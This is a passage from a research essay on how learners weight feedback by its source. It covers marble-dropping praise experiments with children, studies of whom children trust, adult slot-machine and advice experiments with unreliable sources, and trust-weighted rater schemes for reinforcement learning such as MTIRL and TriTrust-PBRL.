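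The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet annoying people by disagreeing with them in public hardly bothers him. He cares about being honest and correct, which is part of how he sees himself. People can also be guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't brainwash a cartoon character into approving.

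The pessimist answers that people who lack company or hold unchecked power often do start to behave strangely or badly. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, "but it's not automatic". His main evidence is one person's introspection. That person describes himself as more scrupulous about honesty than average, and the evidence may not apply to other people, let alone to machines.

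Byrnes would now rely less on approval from particular people. He prefers pride that grows out of something the learner already enjoys, as when Bob's love of wine leads him to take pride in being a connoisseur. An AI that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might similarly come to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. Byrnes would keep some approval from real people, partly because it encourages the AI to respect what they want. He expects this plan to fail and prefers it only because the others look worse.

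Byrnes also sees no clear answer to how long such an AI should keep learning from people's reactions. If it never stops, new technology will eventually create situations where those reactions no longer indicate what its designers cared about. If it stops, what it has learned may lose its meaning as its understanding of the world changes. He leans towards letting it continue, as people do.

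## Whether children learn differently from familiar people and strangers

Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s compared how children responded to praise from parents and from strangers, often while the children dropped marbles into a box. In several of these experiments, the strangers' praise had more effect, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a close relationship strengthens reinforcement.

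### The marble experiments

In one version of the task, the child drops marbles into a box with two holes. The researcher notes which hole the child prefers, and an adult then says "good" whenever she uses the other one. The researcher measures how much her preference changes. Other versions measure how fast she drops the marbles or how long she continues.

Stevenson, Keen and Knights (1963) compared parents with strangers in *Parents and Strangers as Reinforcing Agents for Children's Performance*. Sherer (1971), in *Imitation of complex social responses under conditions of prior positive social interaction*, cites this study and an earlier one by Gerald Patterson as evidence that strangers reinforce children more effectively than parents do. Similarly, Hartup (1964) found in *Friendship Status and the Effectiveness of Peers as Reinforcing Agents* that nursery-school children kept up a marble-dropping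 task better when approval came from a classmate they disliked than from one they liked.

Social distance had a similar effect in some of the studies that Sherer reviews. Children worked faster for praise from adults of a different race or social class. But when the adult had withheld praise, children did better if that adult resembled them. These results don't fit a simple rule that closer people are stronger reinforcers.

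Patterson's later work tested only parents, so it can't show whether they outperform strangers, but it does show how much their influence varies. *It's Marble Season at Child Study Center*, a 1966 report in the Register-Guard newspaper, describes his experiments with children aged 5 to 9, many of them in a trailer that the researchers took to the children's homes. A parent made encouraging remarks on cue while the child dropped marbles. Mothers were no more effective than fathers if both spent about the same time with the child. Children who responded well to the parent of their own sex generally came from warm, permissive homes, while those who responded well to the parent of the opposite sex tended to come from cool, restrictive ones.

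Patterson also studied disapproval in *Parents as dispensers of aversive stimuli*, where a parent from each of 60 families expressed disapproval whenever the child made a particular simple movement. The child's age and sex and the parent's sex made no significant difference. The most responsive boys tended to come from punitive homes and the most responsive girls from non-punitive ones. Parents and teachers described these boys as immature and these girls as tense and angry, whereas teachers had described the children who responded well to praise as happy and stable. Children who learn readily from a parent's praise may therefore not learn readily from a parent's disapproval, and a learner might need separate weights for praise and disapproval from each source.

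The increase in a child's marble-dropping rate is a flawed measure of how well praise works. Suppose a child drops 30 marbles a minute for her mother before any praise and 20 for a stranger, and praise raises both rates to 32. The stranger's praise seems six times as effective, with a gain of 12 against 2, even though the child ends up working equally hard for both. Results may also depend on the apparatus. In *Conditioning effects on two apparatuses*, a young woman's praise changed the preferences of 19 boys aged six and seven on both a marble box and a toy-like gun task, but the correlation between a boy's two scores was −0.09. With so few boys, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, so the study can't rule out a moderate link. But it doesn't support the idea that one marble score measures how responsive a child is in general.

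### Why a stranger's praise might work better

One explanation is that children tire of praise they hear often. Sherer describes the experiments by Gewirtz and Baer (1958) that made this idea prominent. The researchers treated some children warmly and others coldly, and left a third group alone after treating them coldly. When an adult then praised the children at the marble task, the isolated children changed their behaviour most, the coldly treated ones slightly less, and the warmly treated ones much less. Gewirtz and Baer concluded that children have a drive for social contact that grows when they are deprived of it.

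*Differential satiation for a social reinforcing stimulus* (1967) measured the effect in finer steps. A woman said "yafeh", Hebrew for "well done", to Israeli boys aged about five and a half. Each boy heard it 4, 12, 30 or 60 times over ten minutes. The boys then made 75 attempts at a two-choice task, and she said "yafeh" after every correct one. The more often they had heard the word beforehand, the less they learned, and only the boys who had heard it 4 or 12 times learned the task.

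Satiation could favour strangers only if children tire of a particular person's praise rather than of praise in general. *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* (1972) tested this with 40 third-graders, who heard an adult say "good" either 2 or 16 times in ten minutes. They then did a learning task in which either the same adult or one they had never met praised them. The difference between the children who had heard "good" twice and those who had heard it 16 times was much smaller with the new adult. A child who has tired of her mother's praise might therefore still respond to a stranger's. But these experiments produced satiation within ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of praise at home.

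The children may also have been working out what the word meant. In *Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* (1973), researchers told 74 third-graders that an adult usually said "good" either rarely or often. This information alone changed how well the adult's praise worked, and it also altered the effect of the praise the children actually heard. They seem to have judged how much "good" meant by how freely the adult said it. That can be rational, and it could make a doting parent, or the grandfather who praises every drawing, a weak reinforcer.

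Even without any source weight, the ordinary update rule can also give a stranger's praise more effect than a mother's. Suppose a child expects a reward of 0.9 from her mother whichever hole the child uses, but only 0.2 from a stranger, and "good" is worth 1 from either. With a learning rate of 0.2, her mother's "good" raises the estimate for the praised hole from 0.9 to 0.92. The stranger's raises it from 0.2 to 0.36, which changes her preference more because she expected less from him.

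A different explanation is that strangers make children anxious and praise relieves the anxiety. Walters and Ray (1960) repeated the isolation experiment but made some of the children anxious by having a stranger walk them to the testing room. According to Sherer, both isolation and anxiety made praise more effective, though she is inconsistent about which mattered more. Endo (1968) reasoned that if isolation works through anxiety, it should make every kind of reward more effective. Among middle-class children, isolation made only social rewards more effective, which supports a need for approval, rather than general anxiety, as the explanation.

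The anxiety account resembles Byrnes's suggestion that approval is more rewarding when an encounter causes a jump in arousal. If meeting a stranger feels important to a child, the stranger's praise could be more rewarding to her than her mother's, even though she loves her mother and has no feelings about the stranger.

Novelty could matter too, because children have more to find out in an unfamiliar situation. Crandall (1963) argued that adults' reactions are more informative in new situations, where children can't yet judge success or failure for themselves. Crandall's study concerned adults who gave no reaction, so researchers can't assume that silence counts as a reward of 0. The novelty account predicts that a stranger's advantage will shrink as the child gets to know him, even if he rarely praises her, whereas satiation predicts that it will shrink only if he praises her often.

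Berkowitz and Zigler (1965) predicted the opposite of Gewirtz and Baer. They thought that a child who has enjoyed somebody's company comes to value that person, which makes the person's later praise more effective. They expected this effect to appear after a delay, because satiation and anxiety might hide it at first. Sherer reports that the results fitted neither theory, since praise worked best immediately after a pleasant encounter or a week after an unpleasant one. Sherer's own experiment, in which 42 second-grade girls played a mother in a supermarket, was also inconclusive. She expected the girls to imitate an adult more if the adult had been warm and then stopped being warm, but found no significant difference.

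### Working for approval and solving the problem

A reinforcer that makes children work harder may not help them learn. Lewis and Richman (1964) separated effort from learning with a task in which an adult praised the wrong choices, so a child could solve the problem only by ignoring the praise. Children who had just had a pleasant encounter tended to look for the solution. Those who had been alone or had an unpleasant encounter tended to seek the praise.

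On an ordinary marble task, the second group would have looked like the better learners, because the adult decides which hole is right and following the praise therefore solves the task. A child who does better on such a task with a stranger may just be more eager to please him, and need not trust his judgement or share his aims.

The marble results don't refute Minsky's view that only attachment figures change goals. In his scheme, a child who already wants an adult's approval can learn to get it by using the left-hand hole, without acquiring a new goal. The experiment doesn't show whether she would care about the left-hand hole once the adult had gone.

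### Whom children believe

Later research on which people children believe gives clearer results about familiarity. *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. In the first, one adult named familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate adult and accepted her name for it, but three-year-olds did not show this preference. In the second, both age groups trusted a speaker who knew the names of things over one who admitted not knowing them.

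Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing Your Informant*, tested how children weigh accuracy against familiarity. Sixty-one children aged three to five heard conflicting claims about new objects from a teacher they knew and one they didn't. At first, all three age groups favoured the familiar teacher. The children then watched one teacher name everyday objects correctly and the other name them incorrectly. This had little effect on which teacher the three-year-olds trusted. The older children lost trust in the familiar teacher if she had been inaccurate, and the five-year-olds lost the most.

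Either a preference for the relationship itself or reliability weighting with a strong starting assumption could explain the younger children's loyalty. Suppose a child starts by treating the familiar teacher as having been right 9 times and wrong once, and the unfamiliar teacher as having been right once and wrong once. If the familiar teacher then gets four names wrong and the unfamiliar one gets four right, the odds of being right next time become 9 to 5 for the familiar teacher and 5 to 1 for the unfamiliar one, so the child should switch. If the child had instead started with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones for the familiar teacher, that teacher's odds would still be 90 to 14, or about 6.4 to 1, and the child should stay loyal.

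Corriveau, Harris and colleagues (2009) studied attachment directly in *Young Children's Trust in Their Mother's Claims*. They tested 147 children whose attachment had been assessed in infancy, first at about age four and again at about five. Each child heard her mother and a stranger disagree about what something was. The children usually believed their mothers when what they could see fitted both claims equally well, but usually believed the stranger when it fitted the stranger's claim better.

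Securely attached children were especially likely to follow the evidence, believing their mother when it was balanced and overruling her when it went against her. Children with an avoidant attachment, who tend to turn away from their mother when they are upset, relied on her less whatever the evidence. Those with a resistant attachment, who tend to cling to her but are hard to comfort, relied on her more, so the most deferential children were not the securely attached ones.

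In these studies of testimony, children decided what an object was called or what it did, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing. A child can accept a stranger's word for a new tool and still enjoy her mother's "well done" more, or trust her mother completely about the names of animals without taking up the hobbies her mother praises. The children's questions also had right answers, which a choice of goals may not have.

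### Changes that outlast the praise

To find out whether praise has changed a goal, researchers have to look at what children do after the praise stops. Brown did this in *The Effect of Alternating Social Approval Comments and Tangible Rewards* (1969). Sixty kindergarten children pressed a telegraph key for praise, for sweets, or for each in turn. After 20 trials the rewards ended, and the children had eight more trials of 20 seconds each. Those who had worked for sweets dropped below the other two groups.

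Praise may therefore have a more lasting effect than sweets, but the experimenter was still running the task and the children had little else to do. Brown thought the children who lost their sweets might have been frustrated, or might have noticed the change more readily than the others noticed the end of praise. He had become interested in the problem at a day school for emotionally disturbed children, where pupils could earn more than 2,000 points a week to spend on toys and outings. They behaved well in the classroom but became "wild" as soon as they left it, so the points apparently had not changed what they wanted.

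The most suggestive evidence about children's wants is a study of food preferences by Marinho (1942), which Sherer summarises. Some children spent time with an amusing or affectionate child who preferred different foods, and 90 per cent of them immediately moved towards that child's tastes. Some of the changes lasted at least a year. An overbearing or unpleasant child had little effect. In Hartup's experiment, children worked harder for classmates they disliked. Children may not adopt the preferences of the people they work hardest for. However, the children in Marinho's study were following an example, not responding to praise, and the two studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly. If Marinho's result does extend to praise, it would be evidence against letting only attachment figures change a learner's goals, unless the amusing children had somehow become attachment figures.

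None of three recent studies had a parent and a stranger give a child the same praise and then recorded what the child chose to do on her own. *Parental praise and children's exploration* varied only the wording. Its 200 children heard from their own parent that they had done well, that they had done "incredibly" well, or nothing about how they had done. *Mother knows best?* (2024) compares parents with strangers, but as models whose unnecessary actions preschoolers might copy. *Sincere praise and flattery* used different faces for earned and unearned praise to test whether the brain's reward areas respond to reliability.

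### An experiment on praise and goals

Such an experiment could start with three activities that are new to the child and equally enjoyable to similar children, such as weaving, making leaf rubbings and building with wire. Her mother would praise one, a friendly stranger would praise another, and the third would get no praise. Researchers would assign the activities at random, and both adults would use the same words equally often. *Parental praise and children's exploration* suggests a way to control what the child hears, because its parents spoke through headphones while the researchers masked other sounds. Recording the praise would also let researchers match the two adults' volume and warmth.

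The same words can still mean different things coming from different adults. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* reports that people take praise as a sign that an action is unusual or optional. The researchers would therefore need to ask each child how often she expected each adult to praise her and how surprised the adult seemed. They could also measure her arousal. Adding a familiar teacher she isn't attached to would help separate familiarity from attachment.

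The adults' track records should match too. Before the activities begin, each adult could predict which of several toys the child will like, and the researchers could choose the toys so that both adults are right equally often. Children may still start out trusting their mother more, so the researchers should also test how readily each child believes each adult when the two disagree.

A week later, the child would be alone in the room with all three activities and some other toys. She would have to believe that nobody would find out what she did. The title of a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, "If they won't know, I won't wait", expresses this difficulty from a child's point of view (the Association for Psychological Science covers the paper in *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests*). Hidden cameras could record her choice, with her parents' consent.

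The main accounts predict different results:

| Account | While the adults are praising | Alone a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Treat sources alike | No difference between adults | No difference between adults |
| Weight by reliability, with equal records and equal initial trust | No difference between adults | No difference between adults |
| Only attachment figures change goals | Either adult may get more effort | She favours her mother's activity, and the stranger's does no better than the unpraised one |
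| Approval from important people is more rewarding | More effort for the adult whose approval matters more to her | She favours that adult's activity, if she still imagines the approval |
| Satiation or novelty | More effort for the stranger | No clear prediction |

Even if the child chooses the activity when she is alone, this is weak evidence of a new goal, since she may only be repeating a habit or imagining her mother's reaction. Researchers could ask her to give something up to continue, such as a sticker for each extra five minutes. They could also remove the usual materials. A child who wants to make patterns may look for something else to make them with, while one who has only learned a routine will probably stop.

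The experiment would need more children than some of the older experiments had. If 65 per cent of children really prefer the mother's activity to the stranger's, researchers would need about 85 children to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference with the usual statistical test. With 40 children, the chance would be about 50 per cent. Showing that a stranger's praise has no effect on goals is harder, because a small effect is difficult to distinguish from none. Researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference between the stranger's activity and the unpraised one that they would treat as zero, then test enough children to rule out anything larger.

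## Whether adults discount feedback from doubtful sources

Experiments with adults allow tighter control than the studies of children. Researchers can tell people exactly how truthful each source is, record hundreds of choices from each person, and compare those choices with an ideal learner's. The drawback is that the sources are usually strangers or computer programs.

### Slot machines and lying agents

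In the main experiment by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, 204 adults chose between pairs of slot machines online. One machine in each pair paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The players didn't know these rates or see the payouts as they played. A computerised agent told them whether they had won, and some of the agents lied.

The players knew from star ratings how often each agent told the truth. Three stars meant always, two meant 75 per cent of the time, and one meant 50 per cent. The researchers quizzed them on this beforehand. Each pair of machines came up 15 times, five times with each agent, and the players had to keep track of three pairs at once. Their bonus depended on what the machines really paid, so believing a lie could cost them money.

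An ideal learner would ignore the 50 per cent agent, whose reports are no better than a coin toss.

To measure how much each agent influenced the players, the researchers used this equation:

Q ← (1 − f)Q + CA × F

Q is how strongly the player leans towards the machine she has just chosen. F is 1 if the agent reports a win and −1 if it reports a loss, and f is the fraction of Q that she forgets each time. CA ("credit assignment") is the weight she gives an agent's report, which can differ between agents. The probability that she picks machine A over machine B is σ(Q_A − Q_B), where σ is the same function as in the RLHF formula. A further term accounts for any tendency to repeat choices.

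Suppose both machines start with a value of 0. If an agent with a CA of 1.47 reports a win, the chosen machine's value rises to 1.47, and the player will choose it next time with probability 0.81. If the agent's CA is 0.23, the probability is 0.56, and if it is 0, the probability stays at 0.5. The weights are therefore in log-odds, as in the case for reliability.

### How far players discounted each agent

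The ideal learner in this study is a Bayesian model that assigns a probability to every possible payout rate for each machine. All rates start out equally likely, so its first estimate is that a machine pays 50 per cent of the time. One reported win raises this estimate to 67 per cent if it comes from the truthful agent and 58 per cent if it comes from the 75 per cent agent, but a report from the 50 per cent agent leaves it unchanged. Even a truthful report has a limited effect, because a bad machine sometimes pays out too.

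To compare people with the model on the same scale, the researchers fitted the Bayesian model to each player's choices, had simulated Bayesian learners play the game, and then fitted the credit-assignment equation to the simulated choices. The last column of the table shows the players' odds of repeating a choice after a reported win, divided by their odds after a reported loss.

| Agent tells the truth | Players' CA | Bayesian learners' CA | Players' odds of repeating, win against loss |
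|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.47 | 0.60 | 4.1 times |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 0.23 | −0.01 | 1.3 times |

The players clearly discounted the doubtful agents, but not in the right proportions. They gave the mostly honest 75 per cent agent less than a third of the truthful agent's weight, while the Bayesian learners gave it nearly half. They gave the 50 per cent agent about a sixth of that weight, when it deserved none.

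It is less clear whether the players were reasoning badly or reasoning well from mistaken beliefs. The credit-assignment equation described 71 per cent of players better than the Bayesian model did. The researchers then changed the Bayesian model so that its learners could be wrong about how often the two lying agents told the truth. The equation described only 54 per cent of players better than this version did, which is no better than chance. But this version also failed to reproduce several of the players' other habits, so mistaken beliefs about the liars can't explain everything.

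### Learning from a coin toss

Players were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after the 50 per cent agent reported a win than after it reported a loss. This small effect made their choices less accurate. They knew that the agent lied half the time but may not have realised that this made its reports worthless. They may also have been too busy following three pairs of machines and three agents to filter out those reports.

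An earlier "discovery" study by Vidal-Perez and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. Its 104 participants dealt with only one pair of machines at a time, and on average they did not learn from the 50 per cent agent. But the earlier study also differed in other ways. It had four agents, which told the truth 50, 70, 85 and 100 per cent of the time, and in two-thirds of the rounds the machines were equally good, though participants were not told this.

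### Too much faith in the truthful agent

Players departed most from the Bayesian model in how much they learned from the agent that never lied. They gave its reports more than twice the weight the model predicts, and the excess was similar in the discovery study. A player who gives one truthful report this much weight may settle on a machine after a lucky win.

The truthful agent also had more influence after an unreliable one. In some cases, two reports in a row concerned the same pair of machines, and the second came from the truthful agent. That second report changed the odds of repeating a choice about twice as much when the first came from the 50 per cent agent as when both came from the truthful agent. The source of the first report made no difference when that report concerned a different pair.

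A learner who has just heard something worthless has more left to learn, so some effect of this kind might be reasonable, but the simulated Bayesian learners did not show it. The researchers suggest that reliable information stands out more when other information is unreliable, or that people deliberately rely on it to dilute what they have learned from liars. Either way, a fixed weight for each source cannot describe these players, because the weight they gave a report depended on who had spoken before. This result needs to be replicated. The paper's introduction reports it for both experiments, but according to the appendix the researchers did not test for it in the discovery study.

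### Believing good news from liars

The researchers also fitted separate weights for reported wins and losses. In this table, a positive number means that the player favoured the machine after a win or turned against it after a loss.

| Agent tells the truth | Weight of a reported win | Weight of a reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.61 | −0.03 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are too small to distinguish from zero. Players therefore learned from the lying agents' good news but hardly at all from their bad news. The researchers had expected this, because a player can flatter herself by accepting a win as true and dismissing a loss as a lie. The Bayesian models predict a slight bias in the opposite direction.

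Whether lying makes the bias worse depends on the measure. The gap between the two columns is about the same for all three agents, between 0.58 and 0.71. As a proportion of what players learned from each agent, the gap is more than twice as large for the liars as for the truthful agent. In the discovery study, the absolute gap was also larger for the 70 per cent agent (1.60) than for the truthful one (0.31).

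A habit of repeating choices can look like the same bias, because someone who sticks with a machine whether it wins or loses will seem to believe wins and ignore losses. When the researchers simulated players with this habit but no bias, they got the same pattern, but weaker, so at least part of the bias seems to be real.

Half of the 50 per cent agent's reports are wins. Each win adds 0.61 to the chosen machine's Q value, and each loss adds 0.03 instead of subtracting anything. These reports carry no information, yet they raise Q by 0.32 on average, so the player becomes more likely to repeat whatever she has just chosen. If people treat praise in the same way, a source that praises and criticises at random would strengthen their existing habits. A single trust parameter for each source would miss this effect because it scales good and bad news equally.

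### Judging the report as well as the source

Players also seem to have judged whether each report was plausible. Suppose the 75 per cent agent reports a win. If the player chose the better machine, the report is true with probability 0.9. If she chose the worse one, it is true with probability only 0.5, because real wins are rarer there and false ones more common. To find out whether such differences mattered, the researchers added a "truth bonus" to the equation:

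Q ← (1 − f)Q + [CA + TB × (P − 0.5)] × F

P is the probability that the report is true, and TB is the size of the bonus, which averaged 0.21. In the example, the more plausible report gets an extra weight of about 0.08 and the less plausible one gets none. This extra weight is small compared with the agent's ordinary weight of 0.45, but larger than the other models predict. The discovery study also found a bonus. The players could not have calculated P because they didn't know the machines' payout rates, so the equation measures their sensitivity to the truth but doesn't explain how they detected it.

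Working out whom to trust is harder without the stars. In a follow-up, *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025), participants had to judge for themselves whether each source was too favourable, too unfavourable or unbiased. They could tell the sources apart and corrected for the bias, but not enough. After meeting biased sources, they also began to see bias in fair ones. The effort of judging the sources made them worse at learning which options were good.

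### A supposed expert and a supposed novice

Stars show a source's accuracy directly, but in everyday life people often have to guess it from a role, such as coach or beginner. In *The influence of social feedback on reward learning in the Iowa gambling task*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a role changes how people use approval. Students in Wuhan drew cards from four decks, two that made money over time and two that lost it. Of the 192 participants, 39 played alone. The other 153 saw the result of each card and then a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from an online partner, who was really a computer program.

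The researchers described the partner as either an expert who had learned to find the better decks or a novice who knew nothing about the task. Useful partners approved of 80 per cent of choices from good decks and disapproved of 80 per cent of choices from bad ones. Random partners approved of 80 per cent of choices from either kind of deck.

Participants chose good decks more often if their partner was supposedly an expert, but the effect was small. The partner's identity accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, compared with 7 per cent for whether the feedback was useful. An effect of identity alone is not quite evidence of source weighting, because people might try harder when they think an expert is watching.

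A better test is whether useful feedback helps more when it comes from an expert, and it seemed to. With an expert, participants chose more good decks when the feedback was useful than when it was random, whereas with a novice the difference was not significant. But the difference between these two effects narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

If the pattern is real, it does not fit weighting by track record very well. The useful novice was exactly as accurate as the useful expert, and participants had up to 120 rounds to compare the thumbs with the money. A learner who began with doubts about the novice should have lost many of them by the end. However, the money was a noisy guide to which decks were good, so participants may have been unable to tell how accurate the novice was.

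Another complication is that random partners were more encouraging. Participants chose good decks less than 60 per cent of the time on average, so a useful partner would typically have approved of no more than about 56 per cent of their choices, compared with 80 per cent for a random one. A further complication is how fast participants learned from the money. Using a model that left out the thumbs, Peng and colleagues estimated a learning rate for gains of 0.15 with a useful expert and 0.35 with a useful novice. Participants with an expert may have attended to the thumbs instead of the money, but a model without the thumbs cannot confirm this.

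### Advice about pain from a caring stranger

People may also trust somebody because she seems to wish them well. Krahé, Koukoutsakis and Fotopoulou (2024), in *Updating beliefs about pain following advice*, varied the apparent goodwill of a single adviser. Seventy-two women put a hand in water at just under 1°C for as long as they could bear it, up to three minutes. Each then estimated how long she would last with her other hand. "Alice", an actor posing as a medical student, gave a higher estimate, and the woman could then revise her own.

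Beforehand, the women had read comments about Alice, supposedly from earlier participants. Some read that she was caring and attentive, and others read that she was neither. The researchers had also written comments about her ability, but dropped them because they had less effect on how trustworthy she seemed.

The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a woman estimates 60 seconds, Alice says 90, and the woman changes her estimate to 75, the weight is 50 per cent. The weight averaged 51 per cent among women who had read that Alice was caring and about a third among the others. This difference is tentative because it was statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusted for the women's age and hand temperature, but not in another that took account of how far Alice had raised the estimate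 (p = 0.13).

Women who accepted more of Alice's advice also kept their hand in the water for longer. Alice's reputation did not affect their endurance directly, so any effect it had came from changing what they expected of themselves. But the researchers couldn't assign women at random to accept the advice. Those who felt able to last longer may have been more willing both to believe Alice and to keep their hand in the water.

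After the second attempt, each woman predicted how she would do in a third. Those who distrusted Alice seemed to change their minds slightly more in response to their latest experience, although this was only a trend (p = 0.068). A source's identity might therefore affect how much people learn from later evidence as well as from the source. If a child trusts her coach's opinion of her swimming, one bad race may change her view of herself less.

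This experiment comes closer than the others to separating good intentions from accuracy, but it does not separate them completely, because one comment described Alice as "keen to estimate my pain correctly", which is a reason to expect a better estimate. Alice's advice was also testimony rather than reinforcement, since she gave it before the women acted and did not praise them for lasting longer.

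### Praise from nobody in particular

Social feedback might have a special effect even without a known giver, as Sailer, Wurm and Pfabigan (2023) expected in *Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning*. Their 305 participants briefly saw a cartoon face and judged whether its mouth was long or short, which was hard to tell. Correct answers earned positive feedback 75 per cent of the time for one length and 25 per cent for the other. When people are unsure, this difference usually makes them favour the answer that is rewarded more often.

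One group saw a star and a message that they had won a point. The other three groups saw "Well done!" in a speech balloon, a photograph of a smiling young woman, or a thumbs-up. All four groups came to favour the answer that earned more feedback, and to a similar extent. Further analyses supported the conclusion that the groups did not differ, although the experiment could have missed a small difference.

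On this task, words of praise worked about as well as a star. As in the opening example of the tablet that plays "well done" to a child, no particular person was praising the participants. The result supports treating the signals alike when the giver is unknown, but it doesn't show what happens when the giver's identity matters.

None of these experiments used a source whom the participants knew, let alone loved or admired. Lee and Harris (2013), in *How social cognition can inform social decision making*, explain that people judge others mainly by their competence and their warmth, meaning whether their intentions are good. Peng and colleagues varied competence and Krahé and colleagues varied warmth, but even the sources with a warm reputation were strangers. The star ratings in effect summarized a track record, so the discounting they produced is evidence for weighting by reliability. The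 players' goal throughout was to win money, so the experiment couldn't show whether a source had changed that goal. The feedback also reported a machine's payouts rather than anyone's approval.

Researchers could use the slot-machine game to test the effect of a relationship by having each player's friend and a stranger replace two agents with the same number of stars. If the friend's reports then had a higher CA, accuracy could not be the reason. To study approval itself, researchers would need a task in which the friend reacts to what the player has done.

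### Feedback as a message

The players had to decide whether to believe an agent. Somebody who hears praise or a rebuke also has to work out what the speaker means by it, so the speaker's identity can affect learning in a second way. Ho and colleagues point out that the learner must first decide whether a reaction is meant as a message. If a boy breaks wind and his friends laugh, he may enjoy the laughter, but they are probably not trying to encourage him. Cues such as eye contact or the use of the learner's name can help the learner decide. Children are more likely to copy an adult's exact action if she signals that she is teaching it.

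The learner can then ask what the speaker was thinking of. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair and his mother scolds him because he could now reach the kitchen counter, and she knows that the shiny object on it is a butcher's knife. If he wonders why she objected, he may conclude that he shouldn't climb on the counter or play with the shiny object either, although she mentioned neither. If his sister scolds him because she wants the chair, he should learn nothing about the counter, even if she uses the same words. Giving the sister's scolding a smaller weight would not capture this, because her intention changes which actions the scolding is about.

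There is stronger evidence that teachers treat feedback as a message than that learners do. The virtual-dog trainers mentioned earlier taught as if the dog would understand them, and *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports the same pattern both when people judged isolated actions and when they gave feedback as an animal learned. In the experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected it to teach more when the punisher's intention was easy to infer. These results concern what people expect of learners. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested whether learners interpret praise and punishment this way, and they rely largely on studies of how children imitate.

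One such test could use the slot-machine game. An agent that lies a quarter of the time is as accurate as an honest one that knows the outcome half the time and otherwise guesses, since half of its guesses will be right. The log-odds rule therefore gives both the same weight. A person who thinks about intentions might treat them differently, perhaps by forgiving the guesser or looking for a motive behind the lies. Vidal-Perez and colleagues described all their unreliable agents as liars, so they can't tell whether players were reacting to dishonesty or only to inaccuracy. They suggest comparing the two descriptions.

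## Whether source weights improve artificial learners

Researchers can train two copies of an artificial learner on the same feedback, one with source weights and one without, and see which does better. Most of these tests use simulated sources, whose reliability the researchers set. The few that use real raters are closer to how developers train language models, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows how reliable the raters are.

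### Early systems with several trainers

In the Pac-Man experiments by Yamagata and colleagues, the program estimated each trainer's accuracy while it was still learning the game, partly from its own experience. If the points it had scored and the feedback so far gave a move a 90 per cent chance of being the best one, each approval of that move counted as 0.9 of a right answer and each disapproval as 0.1. A trainer who had approved three times and disapproved once would get an accuracy of (2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7 for that move. The program averaged these figures over the moves it made, giving more weight to situations where it had more experience and feedback.

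Eight simulated trainers, with accuracies from 20 to 90 per cent, each commented on about a fifth of the moves. The program's estimates of their accuracies all settled near the true values, and it did clearly better than a version that assumed every trainer was right 80 per cent of the time. In tests with a single trainer, that assumption severely harmed performance when it was wrong.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) describes a system for tasks that rarely supply a reward, so the program can only check the trainers against one another. A trainer with a right answers and b wrong ones gets a trust of (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), which shrinks the estimate toward one half by adding one imaginary answer of each kind. Since the program is never told the true answers, it counts trainers as right when they agree with the group's weighted verdict and wrong when they don't, and it gives these counts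 less weight when the verdict is close. If the verdict has a probability of 0.9 against 0.1, trainers who agreed with it gain 0.8 of a right answer and the others gain 0.8 of a wrong one.

In the main test, 50 simulated trainers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Trust weighting almost always beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage grew as the trainers became more unequal. Voting did slightly better only when the trainers were equally accurate and right less than 75 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier result that equal weights are best for equally reliable sources. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half the trainers do better than chance, an assumption that also matters for later systems.

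### Fitting trust and reward together

Hosseini and colleagues propose TriTrust-PBRL, a method that can trust, ignore or reverse each source. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which sources compare two recordings of a robot's behaviour instead of two written answers. A neural network scores every step of a recording, and these scores add up to the recording's score, R. The method uses these totals in the trust-scaled formula from the case for reliability.

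The learner knows neither the scores nor the trust values at first, and fits both to the same comparisons. Each comparison moves the source's trust by an amount proportional to:

(actual choice − predicted probability) × (R(x) − R(y))

The choice counts as 1 if the source picked x and 0 if it picked y. Suppose x leads by 1 point and trust in the source is 1, so the predicted probability of x is 0.73. Picking x then raises trust by 0.27 units, and picking y lowers it by 0.73. If the source picks x 73 per cent of the time, these changes cancel out on average. If the source chooses at random, trust falls by an average of 0.23 units at first and keeps drifting towards 0. If the source nearly always picks y, trust falls below 0, and its choices then count in reverse.

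The formula fixes only the sources' relative trust, so TriTrust-PBRL has to set a scale. It first passes each raw value through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and then divides by the largest result, ignoring signs. Here is an example with four sources:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trust | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| After tanh | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.10 | −0.91 |
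| After dividing by the largest | 1 | 0.79 | 0.10 | −0.94 |
| Confidence weight | 1.41 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 1.33 |

The bottom row covers sources like C, whose choices are close to random. With normalised trust alone, C would still have about a tenth of A's influence on the scores. The method therefore also multiplies each source's influence by a confidence weight, which is the size of its trust divided by the average size. This cuts C's influence to about 1 per cent of A's. D's influence stays nearly as large as A's, but in the opposite direction.

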